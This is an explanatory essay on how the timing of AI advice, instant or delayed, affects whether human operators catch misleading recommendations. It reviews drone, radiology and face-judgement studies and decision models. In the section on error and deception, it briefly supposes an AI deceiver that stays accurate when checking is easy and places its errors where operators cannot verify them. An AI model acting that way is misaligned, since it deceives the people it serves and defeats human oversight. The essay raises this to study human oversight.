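# Fast and Slow AI Advice: How Timing Changes the Way People Fail When the Advice Is Misleading

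## What advice timing is, and the two ways of failing

Advice timing is the point during a decision when an AI system shows its recommendation to the person deciding. For example, a baggage screener looks at an X-ray image, or a drone operator at a dim video feed, and software marks the image as a threat or as harmless. The mark can appear with the image, some seconds later, or only after the person has committed to an answer. Researchers care about the timing because the mark is sometimes wrong, and when it appears may affect whether anyone catches the error.

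The *operator* is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision. *Instant advice* appears with the case, before the operator can judge it. *Delayed advice* appears some time after the case does, or after the operator asks for it. That interval is the *response latency*. Many tasks also have a *response window*, the time within which an answer counts.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* that instant misleading cues in a simulated drone task produced "blind compliance", while delayed ones produced "cognitive conflict". Both phrases are interpretations of what went on in the operator's head, and inferring that from a record of button presses takes some care.

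### Following and rejecting advice

*Reliance* is acting on the AI's advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A screener who says she distrusts the software, but opens every bag it flags because that is easier, relies on it heavily.

*Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three aircrew died. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that the operators complied with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

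*Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right, as when a drone operator who has sat through several false alarms dismisses a real target that the AI has flagged. It is not a rare failing. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides threw away correct advice. (Such a count depends on how often the AI is right. If it nearly always is, people have little except good advice to override.)

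Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A delay that only made operators warier would probably also lead them to accept less wrong advice and reject more correct advice, so a fall in overreliance is not enough to show that a delay helps.

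Overreliance is not always a lapse of judgement. Suppose a screener classifies 70% of bags correctly on her own, and software classifies 90% correctly, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 34 bags in 100, and the software will be right about 27 of those. If she has no other clue, she does best to follow it every time, even though she will then overrely on the other seven. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by comparing how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree with how often an ideally rational person with the same information would. Overreliance in the plain sense describes the outcome of a case, not whether the operator should have known better.

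### Automation bias, blind compliance and conflict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. But Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found no such bias among their participants in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*.

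The definition requires contrary evidence. If nothing in the image counts against the software's mark, a person who wrongly follows it has made an error but hasn't shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exempt operators who had the evidence but no reasonable chance to use it, because of their workload or a lack of time. This exemption is relevant to timing because a short response window can leave an operator no practical way to check.

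*Blind compliance* is a narrower idea, in which the operator adopts a wrong recommendation and shows no sign of having weighed their own evidence. For example, a drone operator sees a red marker over a shape on the ground and presses "target" before looking properly at the shape. *Cognitive conflict* is the state of holding one's own judgement while facing a contrary recommendation. In this case, the operator has looked at the shape, has decided that it is a farm vehicle, and is about to press the other button when the marker turns red. Researchers can't observe this state directly, so they infer it from slower answers, lower confidence, or brain activity, often recorded from the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG).

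Conflict can end in a right or a wrong answer. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow a cue without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they attend to that evidence and follow the cue anyway. Blind compliance resembles the weak form, while hesitating and then giving in resembles the strong one. As an example of the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's 67 times. Twenty-nine of those changes improved the estimate, and 38 overturned an initially correct evaluation. Those 38 are hard to call blind compliance, since the experts had already formed a view.

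So a delay could turn every case of blind compliance into a case of conflict without improving any decisions, because the outcome depends on how people resolve the conflict.

### Error and deception

Researchers sometimes call the misleading advice in these experiments "deceptive", which usually means only that the experimenters programmed a wrong cue into some of the trials. The participants know that the system can err. Baker and colleagues told their participants that the AI was not perfect and that the final judgement was their own.

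Other designs conceal more from participants. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face had a label beside it, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the labels were wrong. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they had made up the labels. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had their AI always recommend whichever option the participant had not chosen, so it was wrong exactly when the participant's first answer was right. This is closer to an adversary because the advice depends on the person's answer, but the AI still follows a fixed rule, which also leads it to correct people when their first answer is wrong.

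*Misleading advice* is a recommendation that points to the wrong answer, whether by error or by design. The operator cannot tell the two apart on a single case. A red marker over a harmless van looks the same whether a classifier misread the shadows or somebody wants the van destroyed. The difference shows only over many cases, because a deceiver can choose when to mislead. Consider an AI that is wrong on 10 cases in 100, working with an operator who is right 70% of the time alone. If the errors fall at random, about seven of them land on cases where the operator's own judgement could have exposed them. A deceiver with the same overall record could be right whenever checking is easy and save all ten errors for images that the operator cannot read, or for the busiest minutes of the shift. It could also choose how quickly to respond. Rates of overreliance measured with programmed errors may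 therefore understate what a capable deceiver could achieve.

### What a delay changes

Delay sounds like one quantity, a number of seconds. For the operator it can change four things at once.

One thing timing changes is whether the operator has already judged the case when the advice arrives. With instant advice, the operator has no earlier judgement to defend or abandon. With delayed advice, the operator may have one, but two seconds can be too short to judge a hard image, and an operator who knows advice is coming may just wait for it.

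What the operator does during the wait therefore matters. Some operators will keep examining the image, while others will turn to a second screen or watch a progress bar. Five seconds of each is unlikely to prepare a person equally well for a wrong cue.

Delaying advice also leaves less time to check it. If the operator has ten seconds to respond and the advice arrives after seven, three seconds remain to compare it with the image, instead of the ten that instant advice would allow. An experimenter can avoid this by starting the response window when the advice appears.

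Lastly, people may infer something about an answer's source from its speed. Pearson and colleagues point out that people in conversation use response delays and other hesitations to judge how credible a statement is, and that AI output often lacks these signs, so people may attribute high confidence to it. An operator might take a slow answer from an AI as a sign of thorough computation, or just as easily as a sign that the case was hard for it.

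A study that varies "delay" may vary any or all of these. Suppose three teams study the same baggage scanner. The first shows the software's mark five seconds late and keeps the original deadline, which leaves the screener less time to check it. The second also shows the mark five seconds late but extends the deadline by five seconds, so the checking time stays the same. The third shows the mark as soon as the screener records an answer, which guarantees a prior judgement without imposing a fixed wait. All three could publish a finding about delayed advice. The components can also have opposite effects. If a prior judgement protects the operator and a shorter checking time harms them, a study that changes both may find no effect of delay because the two effects cancel out.

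### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of wrong recommendations on which the operator's final answer matches the AI's. It requires only that final answer from the operator. However, Ibrahim and colleagues note that it cannot separate people who took the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Blind compliance means copying a wrong recommendation, but an operator may also match one by weighing it and deferring, or by making the same mistake unaided.

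A better measure is switching. Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant answer a problem alone, see the AI's prediction, and then give a final answer. They counted how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer had differed from it. Guo and colleagues define reliance with the same restriction, as the probability that a person's final choice matches the AI's recommendation when their own initial one differed. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where people saw several AI advisers reach a consensus, agreement averaged 0.94 but switching averaged only 0.67.

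Even the meaning of "overreliance" depends on how it is measured. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each followed by about ten studies. When a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the older convention counts this as overreliance, while the newer one leaves it out because the advice didn't change the person's answer. Overreliance rates measured under the two conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

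For numerical estimates there is a graded measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a drone operator counts 40 people in a crowd, the AI reports 60, and the operator settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) interprets as equal weight on the advice and on the first estimate. Staying at 40 gives 0, and adopting 60 gives 1. Reacting against the advice and dropping to 36 gives −0.2. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare, perhaps under 5% of cases. The weight does not measure whether the advice was accurate. If the crowd really numbered 40, the operator's first count was correct and the final one is off by ten.

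The ratio can be extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a first estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 62 give a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the advice and the first estimate differ by less than five units, and limits the ratios to between 0 and 1. This gave a weight of 0.41 for one kind of AI adviser, while fitting one pooled weight to the single-adviser rounds gave 0.55.

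To measure switching or weight on advice, experimenters must record a first answer before the advice appears. Instant advice leaves no time for this, so they can measure only agreement. If they ask for an answer before showing the advice, the advice is no longer instant. This may be one reason why, of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and only four showed the advice together with the case (some used both procedures). Delayed advice has the same limitation when the experimenter does not record what the operator thought before it arrived.

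Agreement can still show that advice did harm if there is a *no-AI baseline*, meaning how well the same people do on the same cases without advice. If operators give 45 wrong answers on 100 cases with misleading advice, and would have given 15 without it, the advice accounts for 30 errors. If the images are so dark that they would have given 40 wrong answers anyway, it accounts for five. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early flight-simulator study in which Mosier and colleagues made a similar comparison. When an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

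In the face experiment, subtracting a baseline removes much of the apparent effect of the wrong labels. Based on the averages that Pearson and colleagues report, participants agreed with roughly 17 of the 40 wrong labels. But the researchers had chosen faces that people in an earlier study classified correctly about 72% of the time without labels, so participants would probably have got about 11 of the 40 wrong anyway. That leaves about six wrong answers in 40 that could be due to the labels, and even this estimate is rough because it compares different groups of people.

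## The drone experiment that compared instant and delayed misleading cues

The contrast between blind compliance and cognitive conflict comes from a single experiment with 17 participants. Baker and colleagues ran it mainly to test whether recordings of brain activity could improve team decisions, which may be why they report little about individual operators. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government agency, paid for the experiment.

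### The task

Each operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying over open country. Objects came into view on the ground one after another, and the operator had to decide whether each was a target. The researchers halved the light and lowered the sun by nine degrees to imitate night. They wanted the objects to be hard enough to tell apart that people would rely on the AI.

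As each object appeared, a reticle (an aiming mark) locked onto it. The AI advised the operator by colouring the reticle red for a target or blue for a non-target. The operator had 2.5 seconds to press one of two joystick buttons. After two seconds the reticle turned white as a warning, then disappeared, and any later answer counted as a miss. After answering, operators rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

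Every operator flew three blocks with each of two simulated AIs. The fast AI coloured the reticle with no delay and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which a block lasted eight minutes and contained 50 objects, 20 of them targets. Three such blocks make 150 trials, which is consistent with the 2026 experiment's roughly 150 usable trials per condition.

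| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the cue | none | about 0.9 to 1.6 s |
| Cues that were correct | 78% | 90% |
| Operators' accuracy with correct cues | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Operators' accuracy with false cues | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Drop | 36.9 points | 29.2 points |

With false cues, operators did 10.9 points better under the slow AI than under the fast one. They also did 3.2 points better under the slow AI when the cues were correct, so part of that advantage had nothing to do with being misled. False cues lowered performance by 7.7 points more under the fast AI than under the slow one.

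Weighting these figures by how often each AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 79% with the fast AI and 87% with the slow one. An operator who copied every cue would have scored 78% with the fast AI and 90% with the slow one. So with the slow AI, operators lost more accuracy by rejecting or missing good cues than they gained by resisting bad ones.

### The case for two kinds of failure

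Baker and colleagues list this difference among their hypotheses. They propose that an instant cue triggers a reflex, whereas an operator who receives a delayed cue has already been looking at the object, and hesitates and sometimes rejects the cue.

Two other findings are consistent with this. Simulated teams of eight reached 100% accuracy with the slow AI but 74.1% with the fast one, as we would expect if the fast AI led everyone to make the same errors. The group's EEG classifier worked best on very quick answers with the fast AI, but on a wider range of answers with the slow one.

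Because the slow AI was also more reliable, the delay may have protected the drone operators by more than 7.7 points. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. An automated adviser was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others, and was equally quick for both. People with the more reliable adviser decided faster and trusted it more, but they were also more prone to accept its wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that people check an adviser less when it has rarely failed. If that is right, the drone operators should have followed the slow AI's false cues more often than the fast AI's, but they followed them less often.

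Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* that 23 people doing the drone task in the dim scene were right 77.55% of the time. They mention no AI cue. By the same arithmetic as for the baggage screener, the fast AI would be right in only about half of its disagreements with such a person, and the slow AI in about 72%. The operators therefore had better reason to follow the slow AI, yet they resisted its false cues more successfully. I think this is the best argument that delay has an effect, though the published analysis does not develop it.

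### Copying and hesitating

An operator who complied blindly on every trial would score 100% with correct cues and 0% with false ones. With the fast AI, operators were right on about half of the false-cue trials, so blind compliance can describe at most the other half. A simple model gives a lower figure. Suppose an operator copies the cue on a share *c* of trials, and on the rest judges the object alone with accuracy *a*. Then:

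accuracy with correct cues = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

accuracy with false cues = (1 − *c*) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *c*, so the drop in accuracy estimates how often people copied. They copied on about 37% of trials with the fast AI and 29% with the slow one. This difference in degree gives no reason, on its own, to think that operators failed in different ways with the two AIs.

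The model also implies that operators judged the objects more accurately on their own in the slow AI's blocks, at 86% against 80%. Perhaps they looked harder while waiting for the colour, but the objects in those blocks may have been easier, or the operators more practised.

Averages can also hide differences between people. If eight operators had copied every false cue and the other nine had rejected every one, the group would have scored 53%, close to its actual score of 50.2%.

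The evidence for hesitation is even weaker. Baker and colleagues write in their abstract that operators with the slow AI hesitated, and they cite the 61.1% accuracy as support, but accuracy does not measure hesitation. Response times and confidence ratings would be better measures. The researchers recorded both on every trial, but they do not report either separately for the two AIs, and the individual tests they describe compare low with high workload. Their EEG analysis cannot provide this evidence either, because the recordings they used end 0.8 seconds after the reticle appears, before the earliest slow cue.

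Instant advice can slow people down as well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses while an on-screen avatar suggested an answer. The suggestion appeared above the shape during the response period. People answered more slowly when it was wrong than when it was right. If the drone operators also slowed down when the fast AI gave false cues, they too showed the usual behavioural sign of conflict.

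Zhang and colleagues also excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable avatar was wrong, because they took such scores as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task. The average drone operator scored barely above 50% when the fast AI gave false cues. Some operators may have copied cues because they were tired or bored during the session of about 150 minutes, and an instant cue makes copying easy from the start of a trial.

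### Speed and reliability changed together

The slow AI was also more reliable, so the experiment cannot show whether speed or reliability made the difference. Gegoff and colleagues' findings suggest that the slow AI's higher reliability reduced the difference, but their participants had up to 60 seconds for each mission and learned afterwards whether the advice had been right. The description of a drone trial ends with the confidence rating and mentions no such feedback. The operators could judge an AI only by comparing its cues with their own view of a dim object, and they may never have noticed that one AI was more reliable.

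The group's 2025 experiment offers a rough check, because it also paired instant cues with a dim scene. Baker and colleagues report the accuracy of simulated two-person votes with ties broken at random, which must equal the average member's accuracy. It was about 92% with correct cues and 44% with false ones, a drop of about 47 points. (Together with the overall accuracy of 84%, these figures imply that the AI was right about 84% of the time.) Two experiments with instant cues and the same lighting therefore produced drops of 47 and 37 points. These drops differ by about 10 points, which is more than the 7.7-point difference between the fast and the slow AI.

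The 2025 AI was right more often, which might explain the ten-point difference. If so, people relied more on instant advice when it was more reliable, and the delay in the 2026 experiment had to outweigh an opposite effect, which strengthens the authors' interpretation. If reliability does not explain it, then the choice of objects, the participants or chance can shift the drop by ten points with no change in speed, and a difference of 7.7 points is unremarkable. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

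### No measure of unaided performance

The 2026 experiment had no blocks without an AI, so we can't tell how many of the errors the false cues caused. If we use the 77.55% from the September 2026 paper as a baseline, operators scored about 27 points lower with the fast AI's false cues and about 16 points lower with the slow AI's. That figure is a weak substitute for a real no-AI baseline because it covers all the objects in the dim scene, while the false cues fell on only a few, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

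As with the mislabelled faces, a baseline can change how a result looks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy when they saw a model's suggestions with unaided accuracy on the same kinds of items. Where the model was right, the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, people with suggestions scored 5.3 points above the baseline, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers interpreted this asymmetry as overreliance, but the baseline rules out the simplest explanation for people's poor performance on those items, which is that the model's suggestions made them less accurate. The misleading cues may have made the drone operators perform worse than they would have unaided, but the experiment did not measure this.

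Adding a baseline would not have been difficult. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams* (Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues) describes an experiment by members of the same research group in which participants played a game about containing a pandemic and worked alone for the first two of eight blocks. Putting the solo blocks first has a drawback because people improve with practice, but a researcher can instead spread them through the session.

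### How few false cues there were

The fast AI was wrong on 22% of 150 trials, so each operator saw about 33 false cues from it. The slow AI was wrong on 10%, or about 15. A single answer to a false cue therefore changes an operator's score by three percentage points with the fast AI and by almost seven with the slow one. The 17 operators together gave about 561 answers to the fast AI's false cues and 255 to the slow AI's, before accounting for any misses or exclusions.

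Baker and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the difference between 50.2% and 61.1%. If all the answers were independent, which is the most favourable assumption, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 18 points for this 10.9-point difference and just above 0 to about 15 points for the 7.7-point difference between the drops. The data would then suggest some difference between the AIs, but its size would be very uncertain.

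The answers are unlikely to be independent. To simulate teams, the researchers needed operators who had experienced identical trials, so the 255 answers to slow false cues probably concern the same 15 objects. If a few of those objects happened to be easy to recognise, all 17 operators would have done well on them whatever the timing. If the share of operators who were right varied across false-cue objects with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for the 10.9-point difference would run from about −4 to 26. Recruiting more operators would hardly narrow the interval, because there were too few objects.

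The kind of object also matters. In the September paper by Baker and colleagues, participants recognised 81% of targets and correctly dismissed 90% of non-targets across both light levels. An AI that mostly raises false alarms over harmless objects will therefore tend to look less damaging than one that mostly misses targets. With only 15 errors, a slightly different mix of false alarms and misses could move the slow AI's figure by a few points.

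### Answers given before the slow cue appeared

Participants in the September paper took an average of 1.40 seconds to answer in the dim scene. The slow AI's cue arrived between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds after the reticle. Operators who kept to that average pace would often have pressed a button before the colour changed, or too soon afterwards to react to it.

Such answers are neither compliance nor conflict, because the operator gave them before seeing the advice. They still count in the slow AI's results, and they move accuracy with false cues closer to what operators would score alone. In the copying model, only about one answer in five would have to be of this kind to produce the whole difference between 37% and 29%. The slow AI would then have misled fewer people only because fewer saw its cue in time.

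Operators who expected a useful cue may have waited for it, in which case the 1.40 seconds is too low. But after a cue at 1.6 seconds, an operator had only 0.9 seconds left to answer. The colour stayed for only another 0.4 seconds after the cue before the reticle turned white, compared with two seconds with the fast AI. Some operators who waited may have missed the colour or seen it too late to think about it.

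### Contradictions in the published methods

Baker and colleagues contradict themselves twice in describing the experiment. They write that they kept the scene dim to fix the workload across all blocks, but in their account of the procedure the six blocks alternate between low and high workload, which in this series of experiments means daylight and dim light. They also write that the colour of the reticle showed the AI's assessment immediately, without making an exception for the slow AI, which they elsewhere say had a delay of 900 to 1,600 milliseconds.

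The most likely explanation is that some passages were reused from the 2025 paper, whose experiment did compare daylight with dim light and used only instant cues. The two papers share the alternating block order and much of the procedure. They also give the same description of the participants, with 20 people recruited and 17 kept, ten of them women, and a mean age of 24.2. Perhaps the same people took part in both experiments. If so, they may have started the second one already knowing that the AI could mislead them.

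If daylight and dim light alternated in step with the AIs, then one AI had all the daylight blocks, and the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of lighting. In daylight, participants in the September paper answered after 0.81 seconds on average, earlier than any slow cue.

Even if the lighting never changed, the order of the blocks is a problem because it was the same for everyone. Baker and colleagues defend the fixed order by noting that their main analysis compares ways of combining team members' answers, and each of those methods uses the same trials. That defence works for the main analysis but not for the comparison between the AIs, because if the AIs alternated, operators always had one more block of practice, or of fatigue, when they used the second one.

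The authors could settle most of this by publishing one table with 5,100 rows, one for each of the 17 operators' 300 trials. Each row would need the light level, which AI was used, the object's true class, the cue's colour and when it appeared, and the operator's answer, response time and confidence. Readers could then count the false cues, exclude answers given before the colour changed, and check whether operators slowed down or lost confidence.

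Dstl's restrictions prevent public release of the data, but the authors offer them on request under a data-sharing agreement. In the September paper, Baker and colleagues add that analysis notebooks for all three studies in the programme are available on request, subject to Dstl's approval. They also say that the full dataset for the September study exceeds 20 gigabytes, which is too large for the usual repositories. A table of button presses would be small enough to release.

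### A design that would separate speed from reliability

The smallest useful change to the design would keep the existing six blocks. Operators could fly two blocks without an AI, two with an instant AI and two with a delayed one, with both AIs right 80% of the time. Each AI would then give 20 false cues, and reliability could not explain any difference between them.

Testing whether reliability changes the effect of a delay would require a larger experiment, with an instant AI and a delayed AI at both 78% and 90% reliability. If timing matters by itself, the delayed AIs will differ from the instant ones at the same reliability. If the 2026 result came from reliability, the difference will instead be between the 78% and 90% AIs. The 90% AIs would need longer runs, because they would take 330 trials to produce 33 errors. That is a lot for one visit, but Zhang and colleagues had each student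 complete 1,200 trials over three one-hour sessions. One session had no aid, and the researchers varied the order of the sessions between participants.

The false cues should also rotate among the objects, so that easy and hard objects affect every condition equally. For example, the same farm vehicle would carry a false instant cue for some operators, a false delayed cue for others, and no cue for the rest. If each condition had 30 false cues and the true effect of delay varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, a little over 30 operators would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 120 operators.

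Time is harder to equalise. Moving the deadline back by the length of the delay gives operators the same time to check the cue but more time in total to look at the object. No delayed condition can match an instant one in both respects, so the experiment would need one version with the original deadline and one with the later deadline. It would also have to record exactly when each cue appeared so that the researchers could separately analyse answers given before the cue.

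## Advice that arrives before or after the operator has judged

Some of the drone operators may have avoided the slow AI's false cues only because they answered before the colour changed. A standard model of quick choices shows how much harm a delay can prevent this way.

### A decision as a running total

Psychologists often model a choice between two answers as an accumulation of evidence. Suppose a drone operator is looking at a dim shape that is really a farm vehicle. Each moment of looking adds some evidence, which usually favours "harmless" but sometimes favours "target". The operator keeps a running total and answers once it has moved far enough in either direction. Because the evidence is noisy, the total moves back and forth and sometimes reaches the threshold for "target" first.

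Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the simplest version. The total starts at x0, drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, and stops at +a (right) or −a (wrong). If the noise has unit size, then:

P(right) = (1 − e^(−2v(a + x0))) / (1 − e^(−4va))

With v = a = 1 and a start at zero, the operator is right 88% of the time.

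Advice can affect this process in three ways. It can move the starting point, so that the operator leans towards the AI's answer before learning anything from the image. It can change the drift, for example if a red marker makes ambiguous shadows look more like a weapon. Or it can change the stopping threshold, which is how much evidence the operator wants before answering.

A false cue that moves the starting point to −0.5, halfway to the wrong boundary, lowers accuracy from 88% to 64%. A false cue that instead weakens the drift from 1 to 0.3 lowers it to 65%. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two effects, but the formulas Srivastava and colleagues derive for decision times do. The units of time below are arbitrary.

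| | Right answers | Mean time when right | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| False cue moves the start to −0.5 | 64% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| False cue weakens the drift to 0.3 | 65% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Start at −0.5, thresholds doubled to ±2 | 95% | 2.35 | 1.47 |

When a misleading cue shifts the model's starting point, operators who follow the cue answer in less than half the time of those who resist it. The model produces this difference with a single process that has the same drift and thresholds on every trial. Wrong answers are quick because the accumulated evidence starts closer to the wrong answer's threshold. Quick errors and slow correct answers are therefore weak evidence that operators who follow the cue are blindly compliant and those who resist it are conflicted.

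In the last row, an operator who demands twice as much evidence recovers almost completely from the same false cue but takes about three times as long.

As with the baggage screener, some leaning towards the AI's answer is rational. If both answers are equally common and the AI is right with probability r, the ideal shift in this model is ln(r / (1 − r)) / 2v. A shift of 0.5 is ideal for an AI that is right 73% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the ideal shift is 1.1, which is past the threshold of 1, so an operator who is content with 88% certainty does best to copy the AI without looking at the image.

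### A cue that comes too late for half the answers

If the false cue appears when half the answers are already in, those answers are still 88% right. If the other half are shifted as much as before, they are 64% right, and the average is roughly 76%. The cue now lowers accuracy by 12 points instead of 24, although people are no better at resisting it. An exact calculation, in which the cue pushes each unfinished total by 0.5 from its current value, gives 78%.

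Delay also dilutes correct advice. An instant correct cue that moves the starting point to +0.5 raises accuracy to 97%, but a cue that arrives too late for half the answers raises it to only about 92%. If dilution explains why a delay reduces overreliance, then correct advice should also help less when it is delayed. In the 2.5-second drone task, however, operators did slightly better with correct cues from the slow AI than from the fast AI, so dilution alone does not explain that result.

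### Where instant advice acts

The worked example assumes that a cue moves the starting point. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, tested which part of the decision process advice affects by fitting a related model to people's judgements of X-rays. Each of their two experiments had 46 participants, who viewed 196 images of limbs, half of which showed fractures. They saw every image twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people. A line such as "AI: Fractured" appeared above the image, and participants pressed one key to agree with it or another to disagree. After an interval that varied from trial to trial, a message told them to respond faster.

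The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. In the first, participants agreed with 26% of the wrong advice and rejected 18% of the right advice. In the second, they agreed with 22% of the wrong advice and rejected 16% of the right advice. They answered more slowly when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human. The difference was 90 milliseconds when the human advisers were other participants and 47 milliseconds when the advisers were radiologists.

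The fitted model has separate totals for the evidence behind "agree" and "disagree", and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. In this model, the extra time comes from a higher threshold, meaning that people wanted a little more evidence before accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. The second experiment supports this less firmly because one of its four comparisons tended in the opposite direction.

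Participants also started closer to agreeing with the advice than to disagreeing with it. Van Maanen and colleagues estimate that this bias was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. Evidence for the true answer built up about equally fast whether the advice was right or wrong, at rates of 4.01 and 4.05 in the first experiment. If false advice had changed what people saw in the images, it should have lowered that rate. This suggests that instant advice acts on the starting point.

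A lean that people adopt before studying the image can't depend on whether the advice is true, because they don't know that yet, but the estimated lean differed between true and false advice. In the first experiment, agreeing with false AI advice took much less evidence than disagreeing with it (2.84 against 4.57), while for true advice the two were almost equal (3.90 and 3.83). In the second experiment, the lean under true advice was towards disagreeing. The researchers note that thresholds are hard to estimate when people are highly accurate, as they were with true advice. That may explain the difference, but the estimated starting bias may also include some other effect of false advice.

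*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (2026) describes a similar model, which Strickland and colleagues built to explain how automated aids, such as software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths, affect choices. Such a model could show whether delayed advice shifts the evidence total less or just arrives in time for fewer decisions. The X-ray experiments can't show this because all their advice was instant.

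### Recording an answer before seeing the advice

Most experiments on the order of advice and judgement use a recorded first answer instead of a short delay.

In the model, the operator records an answer when the total evidence reaches a threshold. At +1, the odds are about seven to one that the answer is right. Contrary advice from an AI that is right 73% of the time lowers the total to +0.5, so the first answer is still more likely to be right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its contrary advice lowers the total to just below zero, and the operator should switch. An ideal reasoner with the same image evidence would reach the same conclusion whether the advice came before or after that evidence. Requiring an answer first should still matter, because it makes the operator gather evidence that immediate advice might have led them to skip.

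*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the image. The other eight clicked to reveal it after giving provisional answers, and could then revise them.

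On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first went along with 38% of its errors and rejected 4% of its correct calls. Those who judged first went along with 34% of its errors and rejected 6% of its correct calls. Judging first therefore slightly reduced overreliance and slightly increased under-reliance, but the four-point gap in overreliance is smaller than its standard error.

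The 60% cut-off provides a sharper comparison. A finding the AI rates at 59% is nearly the same as one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. At the cut-off, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the advice-first group and by 11 in the judge-first group. The judge-first group rarely revised anything, so part of its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. If so, seeing the triangle from the start raised the chance of reporting by at least 13 points.

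The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. They seem to have avoided its errors mainly by ignoring it. This was a poor strategy, since the AI was 94% accurate and they were 90% accurate. Given how often their final answers differed from the AI's, the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

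When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its advice first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the other group. Seeing the advice first therefore didn't make them uniformly complacent. These rates are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion.

### A better first answer and the same final answer

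*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit from judging first, but it then disappeared. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the testimony in the third case. One group gave a judgement and then saw the AI's assessment, which they had to confirm or modify. The other group did these steps in reverse order.

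Before seeing the AI's false assessment in the third case, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of people who had already seen the assessment. The judge-first group's accuracy fell to 43.2% after they saw it. The advice-first group scored 34.2% at the same step, but this 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

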